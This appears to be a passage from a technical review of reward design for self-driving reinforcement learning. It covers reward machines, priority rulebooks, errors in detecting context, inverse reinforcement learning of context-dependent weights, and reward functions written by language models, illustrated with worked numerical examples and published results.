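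Zhu and colleagues simulated a far more slippery wet road. Policies drove more safely on it when they were given the water depth and surface type, so missing information had caused part of the danger.

Zero-shot tests are especially hard to interpret when grip changes. A policy trained only on dry roads has never controlled a sliding car, and it may have no input that distinguishes a wet road from a dry one. It can fail on a wet road under any reward, even one that would have taught it to drive well there if it had trained there.

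### Separating the policy from the reward

To find out whether a setting needs its own reward, researchers would have to retrain the agent there twice, once under the old reward and once under a setting-specific one, and score both policies by the same outcomes. Write Y(c, R) for the outcome score in the new setting B of a policy that trained in setting c under reward R. If A is the old setting, then

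Y(B, R_B) − Y(A, R_A) = [Y(B, R_A) − Y(A, R_A)] + [Y(B, R_B) − Y(B, R_A)]

The left side measures how far the transferred policy falls short of one trained for the new setting. [Y(B, R_A) − Y(A, R_A)] is the gain from training in the new setting under the old reward, and [Y(B, R_B) − Y(B, R_A)] is the gain from changing the reward.

A zero-shot test measures only Y(A, R_A). Isele and Cosgun's fine-tuning experiments also measure the gain from practice, and Toromanoff's town experiment gives a rough estimate of that gain, 56 percentage points in the European-style town. Neither the fine-tuning experiments nor the town experiment measures what a local reward would add. The theorems on reward transfer concern an agent that relearns its policy in the new setting, so a failed zero-shot test doesn't contradict them.

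The 60-metre example shows what the full experiment could find. The car drives in rain and can see 60 metres ahead, and an obstacle appears at that distance once in 100 hours. The agent maximises its reward in each case.

| Trained on | Target speed | Collision penalty | Speed in rain | When the obstacle appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 80 km/h | 10 | 80 km/h | Hits it at 51 km/h |
| Wet road | 80 km/h | 10 | 80 km/h | Hits it at 51 km/h |
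| Wet road | 65 km/h | 10 | 65 km/h | Stops just in time |
| Wet road | 80 km/h | 100,000 | 65 km/h | Stops just in time |

Retraining on the wet road under the old reward doesn't help, while lowering the target speed prevents the crash. The last row shows that the original formula also works if the collision penalty is large enough. Without that result, rain would appear to need its own reward. A fair experiment therefore needs a third policy, retrained under a fixed reward without the faults that audits have found.

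Toromanoff and colleagues compared reward functions within a single town. They trained agents with the same fixed vision network and tested each on ten routes of ten intersections, ten times per route. Under the full reward, the better agents crossed about 75% of the intersections, obeyed 98% of the traffic lights and passed more than 80% of pedestrians without a collision. When the target speed stayed at 40 km/h regardless of lights and obstacles, the figures fell to 50%, 31% and 42%. Removing the term for the car's angle to the road had a much smaller effect.

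They also kept the reward fixed and changed the vision network. When they didn't train it to label the road, vehicles and other parts of the image, the share of intersections crossed fell from 61.9% to 41.6%. Both perception and reward had large effects in the same town, so a researcher couldn't tell from a low success rate alone which one was the cause.

Even a direct comparison of rewards can mislead, because an agent may fail to learn the behaviour that earns the most reward. Suppose a car under the constant-speed reward reaches a red light that will last 20 seconds. Running the light incurs a penalty of 1 and ends the drive. If the car waits and then drives at the target speed for a long time, the rewards after the wait have a discounted value of about 13 when it reaches the light, assuming ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99. Stopping therefore earns more under this reward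 too, yet the agent ran most red lights after 20 million training steps. The adaptive target speed probably helped mainly by making braking easier to learn. Longer training might have narrowed the gap.

A simpler check, which needs no retraining, is to compute the old reward on the transferred policy's drives. If the score is low, as it would be for Rahmani's end-to-end policy, the policy is failing at its own objective. If the score is high and the car still crashes or breaks the law, the problem is the reward. This check can't show whether a new reward would help, but it can rule out some wrong explanations before researchers train further.

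A fair comparison also requires both policies to have the same inputs, including any that describe the context. CORAL reached the goal in all 20 of its longest drives in the training town, compared with 5% and 10% for two other systems, and Saleem and Kim stress that only CORAL's reward measured deviation from the planned route. But the other systems also used a camera instead of the laser scanner and received no traffic-light signals, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. In a later test of their training method, Saleem and Kim gave every version the same 100 pairs of start and destination, so none could benefit from easier routes.

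Both rewards should also get the same amount of tuning in the new setting, and training should be repeated because a single run can turn out well or badly by chance. CORAL's comparison with its rivals used one run per system.

The number of test drives limits what the experiment can detect. With 100 drives per town, a success rate of 93% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from 98%. A thousand drives were enough for Rahmani and colleagues to detect the difference between 83.3% and 87.8%, but they are far too few for rare crashes, because zero collisions in 1,000 merges is compatible with a true rate of about one in 330.

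The outcomes may also conflict, for instance if a rain-specific reward leads to fewer crashes but later arrivals. Researchers can apply the same trade-off between delay and crashes in wet and dry weather. But people in different regions may disagree about that trade-off, and the results would then have to be scored separately by each region's standard.

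## Rewards that switch between contexts by rule

A designer who gives highways or snowy roads their own rewards also has to specify when each reward applies. The most direct way is a rule, such as using the highway reward from the end of the entry ramp until the exit. Reward machines are a standard way to write such rules. Rulebooks, a related method, rank objectives by priority, and the ranking can differ between places.

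### How a reward machine works

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a reward machine by four parts:

- a finite set U of machine states, including a starting state u₀
- a set F of terminal states that end the task, which may be empty
- a transition function δ_u, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the events just detected
- a function δ_r, which assigns a reward function r_u to each machine state u

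A separate labelling function L lists the events that occur at each step. If the machine is in state u and the action a takes the car from s to s′, then

next machine state = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′))

reward = r_u(s, a, s′)

In a simpler version, each transition gives a fixed reward instead of one calculated by a formula. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee for an office. Reaching the office earns a reward of 1 if the robot has picked up the coffee and 0 otherwise.

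A small machine for driving could have the states city, ramp and highway. Let each use the target-speed term from the first section, with targets of 8, 15 and 30 m/s. The events are entering a ramp, joining the highway, taking an exit and reaching a street. Here are selected steps from one drive:

| Speed | Event | Machine state at the start | Reward | Machine state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
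| 8 m/s | None | City | 1.00 | City |
| 8 m/s | Enters a ramp | City | 1.00 | Ramp |
| 12 m/s | None | Ramp | 0.80 | Ramp |
| 18 m/s | Joins the highway | Ramp | 0.80 | Highway |
| 18 m/s | None | Highway | 0.60 | Highway |
| 30 m/s | None | Highway | 1.00 | Highway |

The policy needs the machine state as an input. Without it, the agent might be unable to tell why 18 m/s earns 0.80 at one step and 0.60 at the next. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that once the policy receives both the car's state and the machine's, the task is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single reward function.

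They also note that a machine with one state can express any reward that depends only on the current step. If the car's position on a map already shows the road type, a branch in a single formula can do everything the three-state machine does. Multiple states become necessary when the reward depends on something that happened earlier. Where a right turn on red is legal only after a stop, for example, the reward for turning depends on whether the car has stopped at this light. A machine for such a region needs a state for "has stopped", while a machine for a region that bans the turn doesn't. Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it can't keep an unlimited count, so it couldn't raise the penalty for each successive lane change without a cap.

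Showing the agent the machine's structure can also speed up learning. The agent has every reward formula, so it can calculate the reward a step would have received in each machine state and learn from all of them. This works only if the machine state has no effect on the physics, as the definition assumes. If a designer makes dry and snow two machine states and leaves friction out of the car's state, a short stop on a dry road would also count as experience of snow, where the car needs about twice the distance to stop. Weather that changes grip therefore belongs in the car's state, even if the reward switches with it.

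### Switching systems in 2026

Abouelazm and colleagues proposed using reward machines to build a context-aware reward. In their sketch, each driving context or type of manoeuvre is a subtask with its own reward, and a transition mechanism moves the agent between subtasks. The drawbacks they mentioned were reliance on the transition mechanism and the risk of over-engineering when designers divide driving into too many cases. They offered the idea as a starting point and did not test it.

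Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, built a system of this kind in CARLA. Their machine has four states, for keeping the lane or changing it, each at a safe or an unsafe distance from other vehicles. A distance is safe if the car behind could still stop when the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. The reward per step is the car's speed divided by a desired speed in the two safe states, and zero in the two unsafe ones.

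The full system has two other main parts. One divides wider roads and ramps into pairs of lanes so that the same machine applies to them. The other holds 11 networks, each trained on a different set of allowed actions, and switches to another when the first one's choice fails a safety check. Yan and colleagues compared the system with plain reinforcement learning, which used a weighted sum of speed and collision penalties, and with agents that try their actions in order of estimated value until one passes the safety check. In the last two rows of the table, nearby cars sometimes cut in on purpose.

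| Test | Measure | Full system | Safety check and lane pairs | Safety check alone | Plain learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | No collision | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8.6% |
| Merging | Merge completed | 89.8% | 86.2% | 87.0% | 59.3% |
| Exiting | Exit taken | 80.2% | 50.2% | 42.3% | 0% |
| Two lanes, cars cutting in | No collision | 92.9% | 87.5% | 38.0% | 5.0% |
| Merging, cars cutting in | Merge completed | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.6% | 73.7% |

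The system's largest lead is in taking an exit. Yan and colleagues also repeated the two-lane test with cars cutting in, removing one part of the system at a time. Without the reward machine, the share of drives with no collision fell from 92.9% to 87.1%. It fell to 37.7% without the lane pairs and to 38.8% without the 11 networks, so most of the safety in this test came from those two parts.

The four machine states depend only on current positions, speeds and the target lane, all of which the policy receives. Toro Icarte's result implies that a one-state machine could give the same rewards, so the experiment doesn't test whether a machine's record of past events helps. The road is laid out like a highway, but speeds are low. The car never exceeds 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the surrounding traffic starts at 5 to 6 m/s.

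*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) defines events using signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measured quantities behave over an interval, such as "a car ahead has been too close for ten steps". Its reward machine for highway driving uses such statements to discourage tailgating, slow driving and staying out of the right-hand lane.

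Agents returned to the right-hand lane more often when the reward for staying out of it was set lower, as intended. The driving experiment did not compare the method with an ordinary reward. In a separate puzzle, where an agent had to find a key and open a door, the method scored 0.98 on the largest grid, compared with 0.20 for standard training. On one of the smaller grids, the two scored the same. The evidence that the method helps therefore comes from a task with stages in a fixed order, which highway driving lacks.

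In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) switch the reward when a passenger asks for fast driving, comfort or a stop. A language model interprets the spoken request and prompts the passenger to confirm it. The comfort reward halves the weights on speed and on keeping a typical time gap to the car ahead, leaves the weight on time to collision unchanged, and subtracts the square of the jerk. For a stop request, the agent earns 2 for standing still and loses 50 for holding or increasing its speed.

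Braoui and colleagues trained separate policies for fast and comfortable driving, both of which obey stop requests, and ran each 25 times on a simulated city road. Neither policy caused a collision. Their average speeds were similar, at 4.5 m/s for the fast policy and 4.4 m/s for the comfort policy, but their average time gaps were 3.0 and 6.4 seconds respectively. The road had one lane in each direction, so the traffic ahead probably limited how much faster the fast policy could go. The researchers didn't compare either policy with one trained under a fixed reward.

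None of these systems switches its reward by region or weather. Yan's comes closest to switching by road type, because it has separate reward formulas for merging and exiting. The merging formula gives 70% of the weight to the machine's reward and 30% to completing the merge. But a person sets the formula for each scenario in advance, and the car doesn't change formulas as it drives from one scenario to another. Gómez Ruiz's machine responds to speed, gaps and lane position. Braoui's responds to the passenger and is the only one whose switch clearly reflects a change in what someone wants.

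### Ranking rules by priority

A designer can also rank objectives and let the ranking differ between places, instead of switching between sets of weights. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe such a method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and used it on self-driving cars at nuTonomy, an Aptiv-owned company. A rule is a function that measures how badly a possible outcome violates a requirement, for example the time spent above the speed limit or the kinetic energy transferred to people in a crash. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

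Suppose an obstacle partly blocks the lane. The car can squeeze past inside its lane, or cross the lane line and leave more room. If the rulebook doesn't rank lane-keeping against clearance, neither path is better and the developer may choose. Without using any weights, the developer can make the car squeeze past by ranking lane-keeping higher, or cross the line by ranking clearance higher.

Censi and colleagues suggest writing a base rulebook and adapting it to each jurisdiction. They allow three operations:

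- ranking two rules that the base left unranked
- merging rules of equal rank into one
- adding a new rule below all the existing ones

These operations provably never reverse a strict preference between two outcomes. Regions could therefore differ on whether lane-keeping ranks above clearance, but none could rank either rule above avoiding a collision if the base ranks collision avoidance higher.

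Because new rules must rank below existing ones, a region that adds a ban on turning right at a red light has to put it below path length if the base already ranks path length. The car would then turn illegally to save ten metres. To prevent this, the base would have to leave out such minor preferences until each region has added its laws, or contain a general rule to obey local traffic law.

Censi and colleagues also suggest learning some settings from local data, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle, so that the car adapts to local driving culture. They argue that this can't compromise safety, because the safety rules keep the highest priority. But those rules protect only against what they measure, so if learned clearances shrink and no higher rule measures near misses, the car may pass closer to people than before.

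A strict ranking also handles trade-offs poorly. If a region ranks quiet for residents above travel time, the car has to accept any delay to avoid a little noise. The region can allow a trade-off by giving the two rules equal rank and merging them, but if it merges them with a weighted sum, it still has to choose the weights.

A rulebook compares whole outcomes, so it must be converted to numbers before it can serve as a reward function. For three strictly ranked rules, each with violations in whole units from 0 to 99, penalties of 10,000, 100 and 1 per unit reproduce the ranking exactly. If violations vary continuously, no finite weights always reproduce it, because a small enough violation of the top rule will incur a smaller penalty than a large violation of a lower one. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend rulebooks as a basis for rewards and report that they have been used successfully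 in planners, which can compare candidate paths without converting the ranking to a number.

### When the context is misread

All these designs depend on detecting the context correctly. A detection error during training gives the agent the wrong reward. After training, a detection error causes a policy that takes the machine state as an input to act on the wrong state.

An error can also persist. If the three-state machine misses an exit, it stays in the highway state when the car reaches a street, because it can enter the city state only from the ramp state. The policy may then aim for 30 m/s where it should drive at 8 m/s. The designer can fix this by adding a transition from every state to the city state when the car is on a street. A formula that reads the speed limit at every step would recover as soon as it read the limit correctly.

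The systems built so far provide little evidence of how common such errors would be. Yan and colleagues took the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly from the simulator, so their machine was not tested with sensor errors. Braoui's language model interpreted 32 of 33 requests correctly, but the test included only 11 requests to stop, and the model mistook one of them for a request for comfort. The passenger could correct the mistake when asked to confirm, but this would cause a delay in what may be an emergency.

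Opposite mistakes about the weather can have very different consequences. In the 60-metre example, a car that treats a wet road as dry hits the obstacle at 51 km/h, while one that treats a dry road as wet drives at 65 km/h instead of 80 and takes about two minutes longer to cover 12 kilometres. A label that gives only the more likely weather does not account for this difference.

Under that example's assumptions, a collision penalty of 66,000 is just large enough to justify slowing down if the road is certainly wet. If the chance of a wet road is p, the penalty has to be at least 66,000/p. With a penalty of one million, the agent should slow down once p exceeds about 7%, but a classifier that picks the more likely label labels the road "dry" until p passes 50%. The designer can either lower the threshold for the wet state or give the policy the probability.

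### Abrupt changes at the boundary

In the three-state machine, the reward for driving at a steady 18 m/s falls from 0.80 to 0.60 when the car joins the highway. A jump in the reward doesn't necessarily lead to abrupt driving. Suppose the highway leads straight into a street and the car has to slow from 30 to 8 m/s, which takes 11 seconds at 2 m/s². Over those 11 seconds, the car loses about 4 points under the city reward if it starts braking at the boundary, but earns about 7 under the highway reward if it brakes beforehand. An agent therefore has a reason to brake early if it can see the boundary coming. The policy needs information about the road ahead as well as the current context, because otherwise the car will enter the street too fast.

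Weather has no fixed boundary on a map, and the machine can switch back and forth when a measurement is close to a threshold. Requiring a condition to hold for ten steps, as in Gómez Ruiz's events, could prevent brief fluctuations from triggering a switch. At ten steps per second, this delays the switch by one second, which is harmless for gradual changes but may be too long when a car drives onto ice. Alternatively, the designer can use two thresholds, for example entering the snow state when friction falls below 0.30 and leaving it only when friction rises above 0.35.

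Another option is to change the reward gradually. In *CoPark*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained cars to park among other moving cars and added a reward for following a precomputed plan. That reward shrinks smoothly as other vehicles approach, so the agent becomes freer to give way. For weather, a designer could calculate the target speed from friction. The 60-metre condition gives 65 km/h at a friction of 0.40, 61 at 0.34 and 56 at 0.28, whereas separate rain and snow classes would jump from 65 to 56. A smooth formula still needs a friction estimate, but a small error in the estimate causes only a small error in the target speed.

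### Eighty combinations

Five regions, four weather classes and four road types make 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 contexts. If each context had four reward weights, a designer would have to set 320 weights. Adding Yan's four manoeuvre states would raise the number of machine states to 320 and the number of weights to 1,280.

The amount of testing grows in the same way. A thousand drives in each of the 80 contexts would mean 80,000 drives, and some contexts would seldom occur in ordinary data. If one region accounts for 10% of driving, snow for 1% and ramps for 2%, and the three are independent, snowy ramps in that region account for 1/50,000 of all driving. Designers could correct the reward for a dry city street many times by trial and error before noticing a fault in the reward for such a ramp.

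The number of states falls if the contexts can be handled separately. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues let several reward machines run side by side and take a weighted sum of their rewards. One machine each for region, weather and road type would need only 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 states. But a sum can't represent a rule that depends on a combination of contexts, such as France's lower motorway limit in rain, which depends on all three. Calculating the legal limit separately and giving it to a single speed term would handle this case without another machine state.

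Many of the 80 contexts may not need their own reward, especially those that differ only in grip. A designer can start with one formula and add a separate case only where tests show that it improves outcomes.

### An incentive to take the slower road

Separate rewards can also distort an agent's choice between contexts. Suppose the city and highway rewards each give 1 point per second at their own target speed. A 12-kilometre trip takes 1,500 seconds through the city at 8 m/s and 400 seconds on the highway at 30 m/s, so the city route earns 1,500 points and the highway 400. An agent that chooses its own route and doesn't discount future rewards will go through the city and arrive more than 18 minutes later than it would by highway. It would choose any city route longer than 3.2 kilometres over this highway trip.

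Giving both rewards the same maximum per second makes the agent prefer the slower city route, because it can collect that maximum for longer. Testing the rewards separately wouldn't reveal this problem, since each correctly favours its own target speed. Without discounting, an arrival bonus doesn't help because both routes earn it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, the city route is still slightly ahead, at about 100 points to 98, but an arrival bonus of more than 100 points reverses the preference.

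Paying for progress removes the city's advantage:

| Payment | City route | Highway route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per second at the target speed | 1,500 | 400 |
| 0.1 points per metre | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 points per metre, less 0.5 per second | 450 | 1,000 |

A reward for each metre gives the two routes the same total, and a time penalty then favours the faster one. The metres should measure how much closer the car gets to its destination along the road network, because rewarding every metre driven would encourage detours. To keep the separate target speeds, the designer can multiply the reward for each metre by the target-speed score, which is 1 at the target and lower above or below it. Like other delay penalties, the time penalty has to stay small relative to the collision penalty.

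A designer could instead leave the route to a navigation system and let the agent control only the driving. This prevents the 18-minute delay, but the agent may still control smaller choices, such as how long to stay on a ramp. Braoui's speed term has the same form as the toy rewards, since it gives up to 3 points per second whatever the speed limit. But Braoui's agent follows one fixed road, so it can't collect more points by choosing a road with a lower limit.

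Yan's reward creates a similar incentive on a single road. When the car is close behind a slower vehicle and another vehicle is too near, the desired speed drops to that of the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle is travelling at 5 m/s, the car earns 1 point per step for matching its speed while staying in its lane at a safe distance, as much as it earns at 10 m/s on a clear road. If the reward always divided the car's speed by the top speed of 10 m/s, it would be proportional to the distance travelled. The car would then earn only 0.5 points per step behind the slower vehicle, which would give the agent a reason to avoid getting boxed in.

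## Reward weights predicted from the situation

A designer with eighty contexts and four weights for each would have to set 320 numbers by hand. A program trained on recordings of human drivers can instead predict the weights from the situation. This extends inverse reinforcement learning, which usually infers one set of weights from all the recordings.

The approach suits conventional planners, which choose a new path at short intervals and can apply new weights immediately. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can't use new weights unless it takes them as an input, because the reward function affects the policy only during training.

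### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Human drivers are not perfectly consistent, so there may be no set of weights under which every recorded drive is the best one available. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, therefore gives every possible drive a probability. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, adapted it to a planner at Volkswagen:

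p(drive | θ) = exp(−θ·f(drive)) / Z

Here f(drive) lists the drive's features, such as its total jerk and its total distance from the lane centre, and θ lists their weights. The cost of the drive is θ·f, the weighted sum of its features. Each extra unit of cost makes a drive about 2.7 times less likely. Z is the sum of exp(−θ·f) over all possible drives and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all the distributions with the same average features as the human drives, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it requires the fewest assumptions beyond those averages.

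Nobody can add up every possible drive, so the planner approximates Z from the candidate paths it generates, about 4,000 in each planning cycle. Training then looks for the weights that make the human's path most probable. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

∇L(θ) = Σ p(drive | θ) × f(drive) − f(human drive)

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the candidates' features. If this average has more jerk than the human drive, the gradient for jerk is positive and training increases the penalty on jerk. Training converges when the expected features match the demonstrated ones.

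Suppose a driver approaching a red light has three options and chooses to brake moderately. In this invented example, the weights start at 1 for delay and 0.5 for discomfort.

| Option | Delay | Discomfort | Cost | Probability | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake late and hard | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 45% | 22% |
| Brake moderately | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 45% | 55% |
| Brake early and gently | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 10% | 23% |

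The expected delay is 0.75 and the expected discomfort is 1.80, while the human's choice has a delay of 1 and a discomfort of 1. The gradient is therefore −0.25 for delay and +0.80 for discomfort. A step of half the gradient changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.90, which makes the human's choice the most probable one.

If the driver brakes moderately every time, further updates keep increasing both weights, because larger weights push the probability of that choice closer to 100%. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) limits this growth by adding a penalty for large weights. The paper writes the formula with a plus sign, so its weights measure reward instead of cost.

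Huang and colleagues also keep each driver's weights constant. They studied highway recordings and argue that the road is simple and that drivers' preferences change little over time. Rosbach and colleagues worked on city driving, where they think the objectives change continuously. For example, they expect staying near the lane centre to matter more on a straight road than in a bend.

### Straight roads and curves

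In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach and colleagues learned separate weights for straight and curvy roads. The reward had 12 features, and the planner received no information about other road users. The researchers compared the planner's best path with the path a human had driven, using a distance that combines position and heading.

When training started from random weights, which are an easy baseline, the method reduced the average distance on test roads by 73% on the straight segment and 43% on the curvy one. When training started from weights tuned by hand by an expert, the reductions were 22% and only 4%, respectively.

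Even these smaller gains may come from learning the reward rather than specialising it. The expert tuned one reward for general driving, whereas each learned reward was fitted to a single road type. Comparing the learned rewards with one learned from both road types would have shown how much the separate weights contributed.

### New weights for every planning cycle

With separate rewards, someone still has to name the situations in advance, and a system has to recognise them. *Driving Style Encoder* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a neural network to predict the weights. The network takes 15 features and 8 control values for every path the planner has just generated, and outputs 15 weights for the next planning cycle.

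The network has to infer the situation from the candidate paths, because it receives no label such as "sharp curve". These paths differ between roads. In a sharp curve, for instance, all the fast paths have high sideways acceleration.

Nobody has to tell the network the correct weights either. If Θ stands for the network's internal parameters, then by the chain rule

∂L/∂Θ = [expected features − demonstrated features] × ∂θ/∂Θ

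The first factor is the same mismatch as before. The second measures how the predicted weights change with the network's parameters. If the candidate paths in curves have too much sideways acceleration, training makes the network predict a larger penalty on sideways acceleration for similar paths.

Rosbach and colleagues compared the network with two simpler methods. One learns a single set of weights from all the training data. The other learns several sets, one for each of a fixed number of clusters, and works out which demonstrations belong to which cluster. It alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability that each demonstration belongs to each cluster:

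P(cluster | demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration | cluster's weights) × P(cluster)

The second uses these probabilities to update the weights. Suppose two clusters have prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the demonstration has a likelihood of 0.2 under the first and 0.6 under the second. The demonstration then counts 44% towards the first cluster's weights and 56% towards the second's.

When the car is driving itself, there is no human demonstration to identify the cluster from, so the clustered method uses the planner's own latest path. This could reinforce a mistake, because a path chosen with the wrong weights may look typical of the wrong cluster.

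### The Hamburg test

The researchers recorded three human drives on a route through central Hamburg and divided the route into training and test segments. Both sets covered four situations: sharp curves, stopping and turning at traffic lights, stopping and starting at traffic lights, and lane following. They then replayed the recordings in simulation and had the planner choose a path at every cycle.

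During training, the expected distance between the planner's paths and the human's fell by 60% with a single set of weights, 74% with clusters and 78% with the network. The network reached a 74% reduction after 22 of the 143 rounds of training.

These percentages don't show directly which method came closest to human driving, because the methods started at different distances from the human path. The network and the clustered method both started far from it. For example, a fall from 10 to 2.2 is a 78% reduction and a fall from 5 to 2 is a 60% reduction, but the second ends closer to the human path. A network that can change the reward weights at every cycle should also fit the training data better than a single set of weights, even if the extra flexibility doesn't help on new roads.

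On the test segments, Rosbach and colleagues compared the network with the clustered method and with four separate rewards, each trained for one situation:

| Situation | Planning cycles tested | Network compared with clusters | Network compared with the situation's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp curves | 187 | 21% closer to the human | About the same |
| Stopping, starting and turning at lights | 232 | 21% closer | About the same |
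| Stopping and starting at lights | 217 | About the same | 13% closer |
| Lane following | 224 | Farther away | Farther away |

The network therefore did about as well as separate rewards in three of the four situations, without being told which situation the car was in. This is a practical advantage over hand-written switching rules, which need the situation to be labeled correctly. But the comparison left out a reward with one fixed set of weights trained on all four situations, so it doesn't show whether changing the weights improved driving on new roads.

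In lane following, the researchers think the two simpler methods benefited from being strongly fitted to straight driving. They also suspect that the network's weights varied too much for such a simple task.

The test left out much of what makes city driving difficult. The researchers switched off the prediction of moving objects, so the planner did not have to anticipate what other cars or pedestrians would do. After each planning cycle, they also moved the simulated car back to the human driver's recorded position, so small errors could not accumulate as they might in a real drive.

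Huang and colleagues found that predicting how surrounding vehicles would react was critical to evaluating possible paths on the highway. Reward weights learned without these predictions may not suit driving in traffic, especially if drivers accept more discomfort to keep away from other cars.

The four situations also cover a narrower range of conditions than the wider debate does. They come from one part of one city, and a car can pass through all four within minutes. The experiment supports predicting weights from the current manoeuvre and road layout, but it doesn't test whether the same network could adapt to a new country or to snow.

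### Learning a mapping from context to reward

Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, give the learner a description of the context that stays fixed throughout a task. Their method, contextual inverse reinforcement learning, infers how this description determines the reward. In its simplest form,

R_c(s) = (cᵀW)·φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the features of state s, and c is a list of shares that add up to 1. W is a table of weights with one row for each base context. The product cᵀW blends the rows in the proportions given by c.

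The researchers illustrate the idea with a bus and an ambulance on a highway. The bus should avoid collisions and stay on the road, while the ambulance should go fast and avoid collisions but may drive off the road. One version of their simulated test used the three base rewards below, shown before scaling. The last row is an example blend.

| Context | Speed | Avoiding a collision | Staying on the road |
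|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Base 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Base 3 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Half base 1, half base 3 | −0.125 | 0.875 | 0 |

The first row resembles the bus, and the third resembles the ambulance. The second rewards collisions, which no operator would want. The researchers chose the numbers to produce varied behaviour, not to represent real vehicles. The blend neither rewards nor penalises leaving the road, which follows from the formula but might not suit a vehicle halfway between a bus and an ambulance.

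To learn W, the method finds the best policy under its current estimate and compares that policy with the expert's in each context. Let μ be a policy's expected feature totals, with later steps discounted. The method minimises

Loss(W) = average over contexts of (cᵀW)·(μ_learner − μ_expert)

The loss is zero when the expert's driving is optimal under the estimated reward in every context, and positive otherwise. The update again depends on the difference between the learner's features and the expert's. An update from a context that is half base 1 and half base 3 changes the first and third rows equally and does not change the second, so demonstrations in one context can improve the estimated reward in others.

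The highway simulator had three lanes and one other visible car. The agent chose one of three speeds at the start and could then only steer left or right. The expert was a program that drove optimally under the true reward. After training, the researchers tested the learned mapping in 80 new contexts.

All versions of the method eventually scored about as well as the expert. Versions that adjusted W in small steps and reused earlier demonstrations needed fewer demonstrations than a version that repeatedly narrowed down a region containing the true W. The learned policies sometimes chose different actions from the expert but still scored almost as well, because several actions can be equally good.

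Belogolovsky and colleagues compared their contextual method with a standard one only in a simpler task, on a grid of 12 squares. The standard method treats the context as part of the state, so 100 contexts turn 12 states into 1,200. Its computing time per iteration grew with the number of contexts, but the contextual method's did not. After training, the contextual method scored higher under the true reward, while the standard method matched the expert's actions more often.

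The standard method was dropped before the highway test because it was slow, so the highway results only compare versions of the new method and don't show that it drives better than the standard one. The test also favoured the new method, because the true reward was a blend of the kind the method assumed.

Their only test on real decisions used 14,591 records of hospital treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The context included the patient's age and weight. With the linear blend, the learned policy matched 45% of the clinicians' choices on new records. When a neural network produced the reward weights from the context, the policy matched 84%, compared with 73% for a network that imitated the clinicians directly. If driving priorities are similarly hard to blend, a small table of base contexts may not be enough.

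Belogolovsky and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by using one context's best policy in another. The limit is much tighter if the contexts differ only in priorities. In an example with three base contexts, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum score is 100. If no entry in the two context descriptions differs by more than 0.1 and the physics is the same, the loss is at most about 20. If the physics also depends on the context, the limit rises to about 6,000, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 100. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the theorem offers little assurance that a policy for a dry road will work well on a wet one.

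### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write a reward function as computer code from a description of the driving task. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents OGR, a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a vision-language model that processes images as well as text, for all its roles. OGR trains a driving agent in the CARLA simulator in five stages of 1,000 drives each.

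At the start of each stage, one instance of the model sets a training goal. Others recommend reward terms, write the reward function in Python and choose the traffic conditions for training. After the first stage, they also receive earlier results and video from test drives. If a reward needs information that the simulator doesn't yet provide, the system asks a person whether to add it.

The system produces five combinations of reward and traffic conditions at a time and trains a policy with each. It tests the policies in the hardest traffic they have been trained in and scores clips of their driving. The model then selects the best combination, and its policy becomes the starting point for the next stage.

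In a published example from the first stage, the reward is 100 for arrival and up to 0.05 per step for progress. The model recommended focusing on lane-keeping and smooth control because there was little traffic at that point. The system changes the shaping rewards as the agent improves, but the underlying goal, which Peng and colleagues define as the rate of successful drives, stays the same.

They compared OGR with hand-designed training and with two earlier systems that use language models. AutoReward writes only the reward, while LearningFlow also chooses the traffic conditions. Each method drove 100 times at each traffic level in an overtaking task:

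| Method | Reward written by | Practice conditions chosen by | Success, light traffic | Success, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Expert | Fixed | 80% | 62% |
| Training with a curriculum | Expert | Expert | 92% | 77% |
| AutoReward, first version | Language model | Fixed | 73% | 48% |
| AutoReward, after five revisions | Language model | Fixed | 85% | 70% |
| LearningFlow | Language model | Language model | 96% | 85% |
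| OGR | Vision-language model | Vision-language model | 99% | 93% |

The comparison between AutoReward and standard training best isolates the effect of the reward. The model's first reward did worse than the expert's. Its revised reward did better, but with 100 drives each, the lead of 8 percentage points in dense traffic could be due to chance.

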